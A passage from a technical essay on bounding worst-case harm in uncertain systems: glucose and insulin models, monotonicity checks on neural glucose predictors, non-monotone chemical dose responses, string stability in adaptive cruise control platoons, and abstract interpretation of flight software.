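| 60 g | 300, then 142 | 276, then 101 | 252, then 73 |

At both times, the lowest value is in the top right corner and the highest in the bottom left. Testing every tenth of a unit and every gram would take 41 × 31 = 1,271 runs and would give the same extremes as those two corners. With five uncertain quantities and 20 values of each, two runs would still be enough, while a full grid would take 3.2 million.

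The ranges here are too wide to be safe, since glucose reaches 58 at one corner and 300 at the other. A designer could narrow the range of doses or ask the wearer for a better estimate of the meal.

The table also shows why the harms from high and low glucose need separate bounds. With a 30-gram meal, glucose rises 18 above the normal range on 4 units of insulin and falls 12 below it on 8 units, while 6 units cause neither harm. Testing only the two extreme doses would find the worst total harm in this row, but under a different measure of harm the middle dose could be worst. Separate bounds avoid that problem, though they give a slightly loose limit on total harm. Over the whole table, the worst harm is 120 from high glucose and 12 from low glucose, so the limit is 132, although no combination of meal and dose causes more than 120.

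### A more realistic model

De Pereda, Romero-Vivo and colleagues (2012), in *On the prediction of glucose concentration under intra-patient variability*, applied the method to the Hovorka model, which describes digestion, insulin absorption and glucose in more detail. They assumed that every parameter and starting value could be off by 5 per cent, and modelled an 80-kilogram patient for five hours after a 60-gram meal and 3 units of insulin. They compared their bounds with many simulations with randomly chosen values.

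The bounds were almost exact for the first 200 minutes. Over the full five hours, the area between them was at most 1.85 per cent larger than the area the random runs covered. Random runs can miss extreme cases, so some of the excess may represent glucose levels that could actually occur. Computing the bounds took about 0.027 seconds. More worrying for patients, 5 per cent uncertainty was enough to allow both dangerously low and dangerously high glucose.

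Parts of the Hovorka model fail the sign test, including t_max, the time at which glucose from a meal enters the blood fastest. An hour after it is eaten, a meal delivers about 0.75 per cent of its glucose per minute if t_max is 20 minutes, 0.90 per cent if it is 30, and 0.84 per cent if it is 40. The rate is lower at 20 minutes than at 30 because most of the meal has already been absorbed. Running the model only at 20 and 40 minutes would miss the peak. De Pereda and colleagues show that the rate at time t is highest when t_max is t/2, so they check that value as well as the ends of the range.

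The two glucose variables can also affect each other in opposite directions. The analysis handles this with two monotone models, one that removes at least as much glucose as the original model and one that removes at most as much. The true solution lies between theirs. This works, but the analysis has to be repeated for every new model.

### When the pump responds to glucose

So far the insulin plan has been fixed in advance. An artificial pancreas gives more insulin when glucose is high, which adds a positive link from G to u. Higher glucose raises the dose, the dose raises insulin's effect, and the effect lowers glucose, so the product of the signs around the loop is negative. *Analysis of a reduced model of epithelial-mesenchymal fate determination in cancer metastasis* (2019) states that if each link has a constant sign and every loop has a positive product, some choice of signs makes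 the system monotone. No choice of signs does so for a system with a negative loop. *Monotone and near-monotone network structure (part II)* states more generally that positive feedback between monotone parts preserves monotonicity and negative feedback destroys it.

Suppose a controller acts once, giving 1 unit of insulin for every 25 mg/dL above 120, and the patients don't eat. In the one-hour model, a patient who starts at 120 gets no extra insulin and stays at 120. A patient who starts at 220 gets 4 units and is at 92 six hours later, lower than the patient who started at 120. A designer who assumed that the lowest starting glucose leads to the lowest later glucose would have wrongly concluded that no patient starting between 120 and 220 could fall below 120.

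### Mixed monotone systems

Separating the direct effect of starting glucose from its effect through the dose still gives a valid bound. Let f(a, b) be the glucose after six hours of a patient who starts at a but receives the dose meant for someone who starts at b. Then f rises with a and falls with b, and f(a, a) is the real outcome. For every start between 120 and 220 mg/dL, the outcome must therefore lie between f(120, 220) = 70 mg/dL and f(220, 120) = 173 mg/dL.

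The real outcomes range only from 92 to 120. The bound is loose because it pairs the lowest glucose with the largest dose, a combination the controller would never produce. Splitting the range of starting glucose at 170 and bounding each half separately narrows the combined bound to 81 to 147.

Coogan and Arcak, in *Efficient Finite Abstraction of Mixed Monotone Systems*, call f a *decomposition function* and a system that has one *mixed monotone*. They use f to build sound abstractions, as described in the first section, by dividing the state space into boxes and working out which boxes the system can reach from each. Bounding the states reachable from one box takes two evaluations of f, however many variables the system has, although the number of boxes can still grow quickly. If each partial derivative keeps a constant sign, the bound is the smallest box that contains every state reachable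 in one step, even when the system has negative feedback loops. That box can still include states the system cannot reach, and this excess can accumulate over many steps.

In continuous time, a designer runs two linked copies of the system, one for the lower bound and one for the upper, which doubles the number of variables. *Tight Decomposition Functions for Continuous-Time Mixed-Monotone Systems with Disturbances* (Abate, Dutreix and Coogan, 2020) proves that every system whose rates of change are Lipschitz continuous is mixed monotone. It also gives the decomposition function that produces the tightest bounds from this method, but evaluating that function generally means solving an optimisation problem at each point. Being mixed monotone is therefore no evidence that a system is well behaved, and the bounds are useful only if they are narrow enough.

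*Improving the Fidelity of Mixed-Monotone Reachable Set Approximations via State Transformations* (2020) notes that the two corners give the tightest possible box for monotone systems. Mixed monotone bounds are generally wider. The paper combines two decomposition functions into one that is at least as accurate as using both separately.

Frequent measurements also narrow the predicted range. De Pereda and colleagues found that 30-minute predictions, restarted every 15 minutes from a new reading, had a much narrower range than five-hour predictions. This helps an artificial pancreas most with its next decision, because insulin already in the body keeps acting for hours.

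### Accurate networks that got insulin backwards

Detailed models have many constants that differ between patients and are hard to measure, so researchers have also trained neural networks to predict glucose from past readings. Kushner and colleagues asked whether their predictions follow the rule that, all else equal, more insulin lowers glucose.

The data came from a clinical trial in people with type 1 diabetes aged 11 to 57. Each network took the last 30 minutes of glucose and insulin values, at five-minute intervals, and predicted glucose an hour ahead. The plain network had two layers of eight neurons. A second network processed glucose and insulin separately in its first layer, to imitate physiological models.

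The test compared two identical copies of a network. Both received the same inputs, except that one insulin value was up to 0.1 units higher in the second copy. A solver searched for the largest amount by which the second prediction could exceed the first. If this maximum is zero or less, no permitted input breaks the rule for that insulin value. Glucose could range from 40 to 400 mg/dL and change by at most 25 between readings. The insulin value under test could be up to 5 units and the others up to 0.1. The solver covers every combination in these ranges, whereas random tests would only sample them.

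Both networks failed because they could predict higher glucose after more insulin. An extra 0.1 units of insulin could raise predicted glucose by almost 25 mg/dL, and the worst effect in the split network was equivalent to about 250 mg/dL per unit. The solver's first examples used glucose patterns rarely seen in patients, so Kushner and colleagues repeated the search with 10,800 real glucose sequences and found violations nearly as large.

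In one case, glucose had fallen to 43 mg/dL, which is dangerously low. Increasing an insulin dose given 15 minutes earlier from 0.21 to 0.31 units raised the network's glucose prediction from 181 to 208. A controller that relied on this network could respond to low glucose by giving more insulin. The glucose readings were real but the solver chose the insulin doses, so the example doesn't show how often such a mistake would occur. But an optimiser inside the controller would search over doses in much the same way.

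A likely cause is that people take large doses just before meals. The food then raises their glucose, but the network is given only the insulin dose, not the meal. Kushner and colleagues removed sequences in which a recorded meal fell between the inputs and the prediction, but meal records are often unreliable. The data also contained few of the most dangerous situations, with only 6 per cent of readings below 70. The violations were larger in the low and normal ranges than in the high range, where people often take insulin without eating.

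### Building the rule into the network

Kushner and colleagues then trained a third network that can't break the rule. It has the split structure. Its weights from insulin to the first layer can't be positive, and the later weights on the path to the output can't be negative. During training, the program resets any weight with the wrong sign to zero. Each neuron's output never falls when its input rises, so extra insulin can't raise the first layer's outputs and therefore can't raise the prediction. The proof holds for all inputs, including values far outside the data.

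| Network | Typical error (mg/dL) | Predictions within 20% | More insulin never raises the prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 46 | 63% | no |
| Split | 47 | 62% | no |
| Split with sign constraints | 46 | 61% | yes |
| Assume no change in glucose | 56 | 58% | yes |

The error is the root-mean-square error on test data. The constraint barely reduced accuracy, and accuracy alone did not reveal the fault in the first two networks.

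The last row shows that the rule guarantees little by itself. A prediction that glucose won't change ignores insulin, so more insulin never raises the predicted value. A controller using that prediction would not detect the danger of a large dose. The constrained network was also less sensitive to insulin than the other two, and a network that underestimates insulin's effect could lead to an overdose while still satisfying the rule. With a typical error of 46 mg/dL, true glucose could also be well below 70 when the prediction is 100.

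Because these neurons output zero for negative inputs and otherwise pass the input on, the sign constraints also make the prediction a convex function of insulin. A second unit given at the same moment can't lower the prediction by more than the first did, so the network can't reproduce a patient's more than proportional response to a large dose.

Kushner and colleagues conclude that monotonicity over a wide range of inputs is hard to obtain unless the designer builds it into the network's structure and weights. Much of the later work on medical controllers instead checks networks after training. *Towards Developing Safety Assurance Cases for Learning-Enabled Medical Cyber-Physical Systems* (2022) describes formal checks of a glucose predictor trained on 30 virtual patients. This predictor too had only eight neurons in each of two layers, because larger networks are harder to verify. *The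 Safety Challenges of Deep Learning in Real-World Type 1 Diabetes Management* (2023) uses Shapley values, which estimate how much each input contributed to a prediction, to examine the effects of insulin and carbohydrate over a longer period. This method can reveal faults in the cases examined but can't rule them out in other cases.

A correct predictor is also only one part of the system. In *Vancomycert*, Sirman et al. (2026) study a neural controller for the antibiotic vancomycin. They point out that current network verifiers can check only linear constraints on a network's inputs and outputs. These verifiers cannot handle the body's nonlinear behaviour, unlimited time or differences between patients, so they use a theorem prover for that part of the argument.

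*SENTIL* (2026) takes a statistical approach to an insulin pump with feedback. Its software simulates 1,000 days in 4.3 minutes, with random variation in the patient and the sensor, and estimates whether the chance of severe low glucose stays below 0.1 per cent. This approach handles feedback easily but gives weaker assurance. A pump that caused severe lows twice as often as permitted would still have about a 14 per cent chance of completing 1,000 independent runs without one.

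### The body's own feedback

Some negative feedback remains even without the controller. When glucose falls, the body can release glucagon and adrenaline, which make the liver release more glucose. A larger insulin dose could in principle trigger a stronger response and leave glucose higher some hours later. Bergman's minimal model omits this response. The omission is often cautious when assessing harm from low glucose, since the hormones would soften the fall, but it could understate a later rise. Kushner and colleagues treat the effect of insulin as monotone on physiological grounds, and they test predictions only one hour ahead.

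Exercise is harder to fit into a monotone model because its effect on glucose has no fixed sign. A long walk usually lowers glucose, while a short sprint can raise it by releasing adrenaline. Glucose may still respond monotonically to insulin and food under any given exercise plan. A designer can then run the two corner cases for each plan separately, but the guarantee covers only the plans tested.

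Monotonicity therefore seems common in parts of physiological models but less common in whole models. The sign test is exact for a model's equations, but a model can pass because its author left out a link that would have made it fail.

### When a smaller dose does more

Chemical regulators often assume that harm is monotone in dose without running a sign test. Toxicologists give animals high doses, look for a dose with no visible effect, and use it to set an exposure limit for people. This limit is the coarse bound, and it protects everyone below it only if smaller doses do no more harm than the dose that seemed safe.

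Zoeller and Vandenberg (2015), in *Assessing dose–response relationships for endocrine disrupting chemicals (EDCs)*, argue that chemicals that interfere with hormones can break this rule, and write that hundreds of studies have reported non-monotone responses. *A Clash of Old and New Scientific Concepts in Toxicity* describes an experiment on DEHP, a chemical used to soften plastics. In newborn male rats, a high dose increased the activity of a brain enzyme that makes oestrogen. A dose 100 times lower seemed to have no effect, but at a dose 37 times lower still, the activity fell significantly, which nobody could have predicted from the high doses.

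Two monotone curves can combine into a non-monotone one, as *Human infertility* explains. Suppose a chemical stimulates a tissue by 10d/(d + 1) at dose d and suppresses it by 20d/(d + 10) through another pathway. At a dose of 8 the two effects cancel, so a tester would find no effect, but at a dose of 1 the net stimulation is about 3.2. This is a mixed monotone system, so the bound from the two pathways still holds. It limits the net stimulation to 8.9 for any dose up to 8, although the true maximum is 3.4. Computing the bound requires knowing both pathways, but a toxicologist usually measures only the net effect.

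Other scientists doubt that such curves matter much for human health. *Toxicology*, a position paper from the German Society of Toxicology, reports that many of them expect thresholds to exist and consider the normal methods suitable, because people's exposure is very low and most of these chemicals act weakly. They cite extensive data on diethylstilbestrol, a potent synthetic hormone, in which harm in animals and people is consistent with dose. The paper also describes the opposing view. Concern about hormone effects has led European regulators to review the subject.

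Counting the studies that report non-monotone responses can't show how common those responses are, because the count leaves out responses that researchers tested and found to be monotone. Noise also produces apparent reversals. If a chemical has no effect and four dose groups differ only by chance, their averages will move in a single direction as the dose increases only one time in twelve. A convincing case needs several low doses, a statistically clear reversal and replication by a second laboratory. A change in an enzyme also isn't necessarily a disease.

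*Health Risk Assessment of Dietary Chemical Exposures*, a review from December 2025, still warns that assessments based on high-dose animal studies may miss effects at low doses. Testing at the limit covers all lower doses when a regulator has good reason to expect a monotone response, but a chemical that acts on hormones needs to be tested at the doses people receive.

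## Cruise-control cars in a line: whether small disturbances grow

Monotonicity fixes the direction of an effect but not its size. Size matters when an effect passes through many similar components in turn, because the effect can grow a little at each one. This can happen in a line of cars with adaptive cruise control, which measures the distance and speed of the car ahead, typically by radar, and accelerates or brakes to keep a chosen gap. If the first car slows slightly, the second may slow slightly more, and the last car, twenty back, may have to brake hard.

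The coarse variables are the average spacing and average speed of the cars in a lane. The fine-grained state is the position and speed of every car, and the harm is a collision between two cars. If 20 gaps average 30 metres, one can be zero if the other 19 average about 31.6 metres. Limiting the averages prevents collisions only if there is also a limit on how much each car enlarges a disturbance from the car ahead.

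### A jam with no obstacle

On a circular road with a fixed number of cars, the average spacing can't change. In 2008, the physicist Yuki Sugiyama and colleagues published an experiment with 22 cars on a single-lane circuit 230 metres long, an average of 10.5 metres of road per car. The drivers aimed for a steady 30 kilometres per hour. Traffic flowed smoothly at first, then a wave travelled backwards round the circuit. According to *Physical demonstration of mathematical traffic model*, in the mathematics magazine Plus, some cars almost stopped and others sped up to 40 kilometres per hour to catch the car in front.

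In *Metastability in the formation of an experimental traffic jam*, Nakayama, Fukui and colleagues (2009) report that the jam appeared after the cars had run evenly for about ten minutes. The track had no junction or bottleneck, and small variations in how people drove were enough to cause the jam.

### The gain of one car

Suppose the car ahead speeds up and slows down regularly by 1 metre per second. In a linear model, the follower's speed varies at the same frequency, by γ metres per second. The factor γ, called the follower's *gain*, depends on the frequency. If every car has the same gain, the twentieth follower's speed varies by γ²⁰ metres per second. Over 20 cars, a gain of 1.05 multiplies the disturbance by about 2.65, while a gain of 0.95 multiplies it by about 0.36.

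A line of cars is *string stable* if disturbances don't grow as they pass from car to car. For a linear model, this means γ is at most 1 at every frequency. *String stability and a delay-based spacing policy for vehicle platoons* (2017) stresses that the bounds should not depend on the length of the line, so that cars can join or leave without affecting stability.

A common model of adaptive cruise control sets a car's acceleration to

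dv/dt = k₁(s − s₀ − hv) + k₂(u − v)

where v is the car's speed, u the speed of the car ahead, s the gap and s₀ the gap at a standstill. The *time gap* h is the number of seconds the car should stay behind the one ahead. The constants k₁ and k₂ set how strongly the car responds to an error in the gap and to a difference in speed. If u varies with angular frequency ω, solving the equation gives

γ² = (k₁² + k₂²ω²) ÷ [(k₁ − ω²)² + (k₁h + k₂)²ω²]

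Comparing the numerator with the denominator shows that γ is at most 1 at every frequency exactly when

k₁h² + 2k₂h ≥ 2

With any positive k₁ and k₂, a single car settles behind a leader that drives at a steady speed. A manufacturer who tested only that case could approve a car that amplifies every slow disturbance.

The condition also rules out keeping the same distance in metres at every speed, because h is then zero and so is the left-hand side, whatever k₁ and k₂ are. Cars that keep a fixed distance therefore need more information. *On Disturbance Propagation in Vehicular Platoons with Different Communication Ranges* (2022) notes that a fixed distance can work if the leading car broadcasts its movements to all the others.

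A limit on speed variations also limits how much each gap changes, because the gap between two cars changes at a rate equal to the difference in their speeds. Suppose the leader's speed rises and falls by 1 metre per second around its average, with a period of 40 seconds. In a string-stable line, the speeds of neighbouring cars then never differ by more than 2 metres per second, so no gap shrinks more than about 13 metres below its average, however long the line is.

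This calculation covers steady oscillations. A single sharp brake can still produce a larger dip in the follower's speed than in the leader's, even if γ never exceeds 1. A stricter condition, *overdamped* string stability, prevents this. Korbmacher, Khound and Tordeux (2025) compare the two conditions in *Understanding Collective Stability of ACC Systems*, using a simple model in which a car responds only to its gap and its own speed. With a time gap of 2 seconds, the car's response time can be at most 1 second for ordinary string stability and 0.5 seconds for the overdamped version.

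### Seven commercial systems

Gunter, Gloudemans and colleagues (2019), in *Are commercially implemented adaptive cruise control systems string stable?*, tested seven 2018 car models from two manufacturers. Each car followed a lead car through planned speed changes, and the researchers recorded more than 1,200 miles of driving. They fitted the model above, with an added sensor delay, to each car at its shortest and longest gap settings, and found all seven string unstable at both.

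Within the model, all fourteen fits fall well short of the condition. Its left-hand side has to reach 2, but even without the delay it is only between about 0.3 and 0.9.

This conclusion still depends on how well a linear model describes software that the manufacturers keep secret. The linear model fitted a hybrid car poorly, partly because the car braked much better than it accelerated. Gunter and colleagues therefore tested one type of car in a real line of eight. The leader slowed from 50 to 44 miles per hour, and seven identical cars followed with cruise control at the shortest following setting. Each braked harder than the one ahead. The last car slowed by 25 miles per hour, which took it below the minimum speed for its cruise control, so control returned to the driver.

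This corresponds to an average growth of about 23 per cent per car. The fitted model had predicted that the last car would slow only to about 33 miles per hour, so it underestimated the slowdown. No cars collided, and the drivers could intervene. Gunter and colleagues warn that a collision in their simulations doesn't imply one on the road, because the simulations leave out automatic emergency braking.

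In an earlier test of a luxury electric car, *Model based string stability of adaptive cruise control systems using field data* (Gunter, Janssen and colleagues, 2019) found that moderately long lines of cars could damp some disturbances even though the fitted models were string unstable. String stability covers disturbances of every frequency and lines of any length, so a short line that meets only certain disturbances can damp them without being string stable.

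### Contraction and incremental stability

Lines of cars are a special case of a more general problem, and engineers have conditions for it that also cover nonlinear systems. One is *contraction*, which Winfried Lohmiller and Jean-Jacques Slotine set out in 1998. A system is contracting if any two of its trajectories converge exponentially at a guaranteed rate λ.

Suppose a cruise control with no car ahead obeys dv/dt = −λ(v − 25), with speeds in metres per second. If two such cars start at different speeds, the difference e between them follows de/dt = −λe, so

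e(t) = e(0) × e^(−λt)

With λ = 0.5 per second, a difference of 10 metres per second falls to about 1.4 in four seconds. Now suppose wind and hills push one of the cars with an acceleration of at most d. Then the size of the difference satisfies

d|e|/dt ≤ −λ|e| + d

The right-hand side is negative whenever |e| is above d/λ, so after the initial difference has died away, the deviation is at most d/λ. If d is 0.2 metres per second squared, the deviation is at most 0.4 metres per second.

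*Stable Concurrent Synchronization in Dynamic System Networks* states the same bound for systems with many variables, using ordinary distance to measure the difference between two states. Some systems contract only if the variables have unequal weights, and the bound then includes an extra factor that grows as the weights become more unequal.

The argument assumes that the rate λ holds everywhere the system can go, but it still works with some error in the model. *Non-Euclidean Contraction Theory for Robust Nonlinear Stability* (2021) proves that if a system contracts at rate c, and an omitted effect can push trajectories apart at a rate of at most d, where d is less than c, the combined system still contracts at rate c − d. If the true rate were 0.3 instead of 0.5, the limit on the speed deviation would rise from 0.4 to about 0.67 metres per second.

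Contraction guarantees that trajectories settle, but they can also settle without it. Every trajectory of dx/dt = −x³ approaches zero, but near zero the approach is slower than any exponential. Adding a constant push of 0.001 moves the resting point from zero to 0.1, a hundred times the size of the push. A system without a guaranteed rate of convergence can therefore be stable and still respond strongly to small disturbances.

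*Incremental stability* covers two copies of a system that receive different inputs. Their states must end up within a distance that depends only on the difference between the inputs. For a contracting system whose rate of change depends on the input with a Lipschitz constant of ℓ,

eventual difference in state ≤ (ℓ/λ) × largest difference in input

In a line of cars, the input to each car is the speed of the car ahead. Even if the effect of each car's own starting speed fades quickly, the line can still amplify disturbances if ℓ is larger than λ. The same multiplication governs how prediction errors grow in learned models, with time steps in place of cars. Incremental stability also lets engineers replace some systems with simpler models that stay within a fixed error, a relation known as approximate bisimulation.

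But incremental stability is more than safety requires. A light switch is safe in either position. Two identical switches can stay in different positions forever, so they are not incrementally stable.

### Feedback loops

On a straight road, a disturbance passes each car once and leaves at the back. On a circular road, it returns to the first car. The *small-gain theorem*, which the control theorist George Zames published in 1966, covers such loops. Suppose two components feed each other, with signals of size a and b, gains g₁ and g₂, and outside disturbances d₁ and d₂:

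a ≤ g₁b + d₁

b ≤ g₂a + d₂

Substituting the second line into the first gives

a ≤ (d₁ + g₁d₂) ÷ (1 − g₁g₂)

as long as g₁g₂ is below 1. If the gains are 0.8 and 0.9 and the only disturbance is d₁ = 1, then a is at most about 3.6. The theorem assumes that each gain holds for every signal that can occur, including large ones.

The theorem's condition does not account for timing, so it is sufficient for stability but not necessary. Suppose a car's speed error x dies away by itself as dx/dt = −x, and a controller adds a correction of −10x. The gain around the loop is 10, so the theorem does not guarantee stability. But the combined equation is dx/dt = −11x, which is stable and settles faster than before, because the correction always opposes the error.

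The theorem suggests how a single car could stop a jam on a circular road. If 20 drivers each have a gain of 1.05, their gains multiply to 2.65. Adding one car with a gain below 1 ÷ 2.65, or about 0.38, brings the product for the whole loop below 1 without the other drivers changing anything.

### One controlled car among twenty

Stern, Cui and colleagues (2017) tried this in *Dissipation of stop-and-go waves via control of autonomous vehicles*, with 21 or 22 cars on a circular track 260 metres around. They told the drivers to follow the car ahead without tailgating but to catch up whenever a gap opened. Once a wave had formed, one car switched to a different driving method. In experiment A, a program held a set speed unless the gap became too small. In B, a trained driver did much the same by hand. In C, a program calculated the average speed and kept the car close to it.

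The table compares traffic with waves and traffic under control in the data of Stern and colleagues.

| Experiment | Standard deviation of speed (m/s) | Hard braking events per car per km | Cars per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3.31, then 0.64 | 8.58, then 0.12 | 1,827, then 2,085 |
| B | 2.36, then 1.19 | 9.50, then 2.27 | 1,828, then 2,008 |
| C | 3.85, then 1.74 | 9.66, then 2.47 | 1,755, then 1,711 |

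The figures under control come from the best interval in each run, so they make the method look better than it was over the whole run. Each experiment was also run only once. Still, chance is an unlikely explanation for the result in A, because the wave changed when the control did. It nearly vanished at a set speed of 7.5 metres per second, returned at 8, weakened again at 7.5 and reappeared when a human took over. At 8 metres per second the car was faster than the traffic, so it kept having to slow down.

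Experiment A also shows how little the coarse variables tell us about hard braking. At a set speed of 7 metres per second, the average spacing was the same as during the wave and the average speed was only 5 per cent higher, but hard braking was about 40 times rarer.

### The trial on Interstate 24

A real motorway has several lanes, and drivers can move into any gap a controlled car leaves. In November 2022, the CIRCLES consortium of universities tested the idea on a busy stretch of Interstate 24 near Nashville, Tennessee. Vanderbilt University's *Circles Consortium concluded 5-day open-track study using I-24 Motion Testbed* describes five days of driving with 100 specially equipped Nissan Rogues. *Hierarchical Speed Planner for Automated Vehicles* gives the length of the stretch as 14.5 kilometres.

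According to *Traffic Control via Connected and Automated Vehicles (CAVs)*, a central program combined live traffic data with reports from the cars and sent each car a target speed over the mobile network. Software in each car then adjusted the speed using the car's own sensors.

In a later analysis, *Traffic smoothing using explicit local controllers*, Hayat, Alanqary and colleagues (2023) report that a single car in one of the four lanes reduced both the oscillations in speed over time and the differences in speed between vehicles. Roadside cameras tracked all the vehicles on that stretch, so the researchers could measure the effect on other people's cars.

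This is evidence that smoothing can work outside a closed track, but it is harder to interpret than the ring experiment because nobody can repeat the same rush hour without the controlled car, and traffic can become smoother for other reasons. A result for one car also doesn't establish what 100 cars did for the whole road. The energy savings of at least 10 per cent given in Vanderbilt University's *CIRCLES* are what the project hoped to achieve.

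### When brakes reach their limit

Linear models have no maximum braking force. At the growth rate in Gunter and colleagues' line of eight cars, a 6-mile-per-hour dip in speed would grow to about 104 miles per hour after 14 followers, so a linear model would give cars travelling at 50 miles per hour a negative speed.

Li and Zhou (2025), in *Nonlinear Oscillatory Response of Automated Vehicle Car-following*, study how automated vehicles respond when limits on speed and acceleration cut off the response. They replace each limit with a gain that falls as the signal gets larger. Suppose a string-stable controller commands a lorry to produce accelerations that swing between −2 and 2 metres per second squared, but the lorry can manage only 1 in either direction. The main component of the lorry's actual acceleration is then about 61 per cent of the commanded acceleration.

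In simulations, this method predicted the size of the oscillations better than linear analysis, which tends to overestimate them and can be wrong about whether a line of cars is stable. Li and Zhou did not test the method on the road.

Smaller oscillations in speed don't necessarily mean fewer collisions, because a car that can't brake hard enough can still hit the one ahead. Suppose two cars travel at 30 metres per second with a gap of 33 metres, and the front car brakes at 0.8 times the acceleration of gravity, stopping in 57 metres. The second car then has 90 metres in which to stop. If it can brake at only 0.5 times gravity, it needs 92 metres, so it hits the front car even if both drivers brake at the same instant. No test for small disturbances would detect this.

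Trakas, Bechlioulis and Berger (2026), in *Safe Platooning under Input Constraints with Link-Wise Velocity String Stability*, build braking limits into the controller. The required gap includes an extra distance of roughly

(v² − u²) ÷ 2g(c − w)

whenever the follower's speed v is greater than the speed u of the car ahead. Here g is the acceleration of gravity, c the braking that every car can guarantee, as a fraction of g, and w the most that slopes and other disturbances can take away from it. At 30 metres per second behind a car doing 25, with c = 0.8 and w = 0.1, the extra distance is 20 metres.

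Trakas and colleagues prove that, under stated conditions on the cars, the controller settings and the starting positions, no cars collide and every car stays within its braking limit. They also prove that each car's speed stays within the range covered by its own starting speed and the speeds of the car ahead, apart from a fixed margin Θ. This margin is the same for every car, so applying the result car by car lets the margins add up to 100Θ over 100 cars. They therefore need separate bounds, independent of the length of the line, on speeds and spacing errors. In simulations with up to 100 followers, the largest deviation from the leader's speed hardly changed in the longer lines.

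The proof depends on c, which is a property of tyres, brakes and the road surface. An icy road can lower c for all the cars at once without changing their average speed or spacing.

### Comfort and short gaps

Korbmacher and colleagues attribute the instability of commercial systems to manufacturers who give priority to a smooth, comfortable ride, which makes the cars respond slowly. The fitted values of Gunter and colleagues are consistent with this explanation, though they can't reveal anyone's intentions. If the sensors have a delay of τ seconds, slow disturbances grow unless

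k₁h² + 2k₂h ≥ 2 + 2τ(k₁h + k₂)

In the line of eight cars, the time gap was about 0.82 seconds and the fitted delay was 0.95 seconds. When the delay is longer than the time gap, no positive values of k₁ and k₂ satisfy the condition, so a stronger response cannot make up for the delay.

At the longest setting, the same model of car had a time gap of 2.05 seconds and a delay of 0.99, so a stronger response could help. But k₂ would have to rise from 0.17 to at least 0.94. If the car ahead slowed by 2 metres per second, the immediate braking would increase from about 0.3 to 1.9 metres per second squared, and passengers would feel every small change in traffic. (The delays are uncertain because the fitting procedure allowed at most 1 second, and several cars came close to that limit.)

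The designer could instead keep the gentler response and lengthen the gap. With the k₁, k₂ and delay from the shortest setting, the time gap would have to be at least 3.5 seconds. At 30 metres per second, that would cut lane capacity from about 2,900 cars an hour to about 900, and other drivers would keep moving into the gaps.

Longer time gaps alone don't always make a line of cars stable. Korbmacher and colleagues cite a comparison of several road tests in which longer gaps promoted stability, but Gunter and colleagues found instability even at the longest settings. One reason may be that the cars also respond more gently at those settings. In the model of car from the eight-car line, k₂ halved when the time gap increased from 0.82 to 2.05 seconds.

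It is also unclear whether commercial systems are worse than human drivers, who cause jams too. Gunter and colleagues caution that the systems they tested might still amplify disturbances less than people do. Korbmacher and colleagues conclude that such systems often perform worse than people, because the systems respond slowly and don't anticipate.

Radio links between cars relax the trade-off by shortening the delay. In a 2014 test that Korbmacher and colleagues describe, four cars were unstable with ordinary adaptive cruise control and stable when they shared data. *An Energy-Efficient Lyapunov-Based Cooperative Adaptive Cruise Controller for Electric Vehicles* (2026) simulated connected cars on a standard test cycle with aggressive driving. Disturbances still grew along the line at a time gap of 0.2 seconds, but not at gaps above 0.4 seconds.

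*Experimentally-Driven Analysis of Stability in Connected Vehicle Platooning* (2025) tested a physical line of four vehicles, with a controller that used data from two vehicles ahead where possible. The controller's settings met the mathematical test for string stability. Such a short line is a weak check on that test, though, because a gain of 1.05 at each follower would increase a disturbance by only 16 per cent over three followers, which is easy to mistake for noise.

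## Verified flight software and neural networks: rounding errors beneath the proof

A small error can grow as it passes down a line of cars. Errors can also grow inside a computer, which stores most numbers to a limited number of digits and rounds the results of its calculations.

Engineers proving a program safe can't test every input, so they analyse a simplified description of it. For an airliner's flight software, the coarse variable is a set of ranges for the program's variables and relations between them. The fine-grained state is the exact contents of the computer's memory at each step. The harm is a run-time error, such as a division by zero, which could stop the program or make it behave unpredictably. The proof protects passengers only if the description covers everything the computer can do, including rounding.

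### Ranges instead of values

Patrick and Radhia Cousot set out the general method, *abstract interpretation*, in 1977. It replaces a set of program states with a simpler description. Suppose a variable x can be 1, 4 or 7. The *abstraction map* α turns this set into the smallest interval that contains it, [1, 7]. The *concretisation map* γ turns the interval into the set of all numbers from 1 to 7. This set includes every value x can take, along with some it cannot.

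Each step of the program then needs an abstract version that works on descriptions. Let F be the real step, applied to every state in a set, and F# the abstract step. The abstract step is *sound* if, for every description a,

F(γ(a)) ⊆ γ(F#(a))

The left-hand side is the set of states that the program can reach in one step, and the right-hand side is the set that the new description allows. If every step is sound, so is any sequence of steps, so the program can't reach a harmful state that the final description excludes. This is a sound abstraction in the sense of the first section, except that descriptions, unlike fibres, can overlap, as [0, 5] and [3, 8] do.

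A sound result can still be imprecise. Suppose x is between 0 and 10 and the program computes x − x. The rule for subtracting intervals is

[a, b] − [c, d] = [a − d, b − c]

which gives [0, 10] − [0, 10] = [−10, 10]. The true answer, 0, is in this interval, so the result is sound. But if the program then divides by x − x + 5, the analysis puts the divisor between −5 and 15 and has to warn of a possible division by zero. The real divisor is always 5, so this is a *false alarm*.

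The alarm arises because the intervals don't record that both numbers are the same x. Tracking relations between variables fixes this. Suppose the program copies x into y and later computes x − y. The *octagon* description stores limits on the sums and differences of pairs of variables, so it records that x − y is at least 0 and at most 0, and the alarm disappears.

Relations can also involve yes-or-no variables. École Normale Supérieure's *The Astrée Static Analyzer*, the web page of an analyser that Airbus has used on its flight-control software, gives the example of a program that records in a variable B whether X is zero, and divides by X only if it isn't. Tracking the ranges of B and X separately would cause a false alarm about division by zero, which can be prevented by storing which values of X go with each value of B. Storing every such relation would take far too much computation,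 since 20 yes-or-no variables have more than a million combinations and control programs contain thousands of these variables, so the designers have to choose which relations to keep.

### Loops and filters

Flight-control software repeats one loop for as long as it runs, reading the sensors, computing commands, sending them and waiting for the next clock tick. The analyser can't follow every pass, so it looks for an *invariant*, a description of the program's state that, if true before a pass through the loop, is still true after it.

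In one of the École Normale Supérieure's examples, a variable starts at 5 and each pass changes it from x to 0.9x + 35. Its range is [5, 39.5] after one pass and [5, 70.55] after two, and the upper end keeps rising. To stop this, analysers use *widening*, which jumps to a larger limit, perhaps from a list such as 100 and 1,000. A limit of 100 fails because a pass that starts at 100 ends at 125, but 1,000 works because a pass that starts at or below 1,000 cannot end above 935. Repeating the calculation then lowers the limit to 935, 876.5 and so on, towards the true limit of 350.

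Intervals don't work for the digital filters common in control software. A filter smooths a signal by combining new inputs with its own earlier outputs. The filter in the same example adds 1.5 times its last output and subtracts 0.7 times the one before that. If both outputs are between −M and M, interval arithmetic allows the next to be as large as 2.2M, so the bound more than doubles on every pass.

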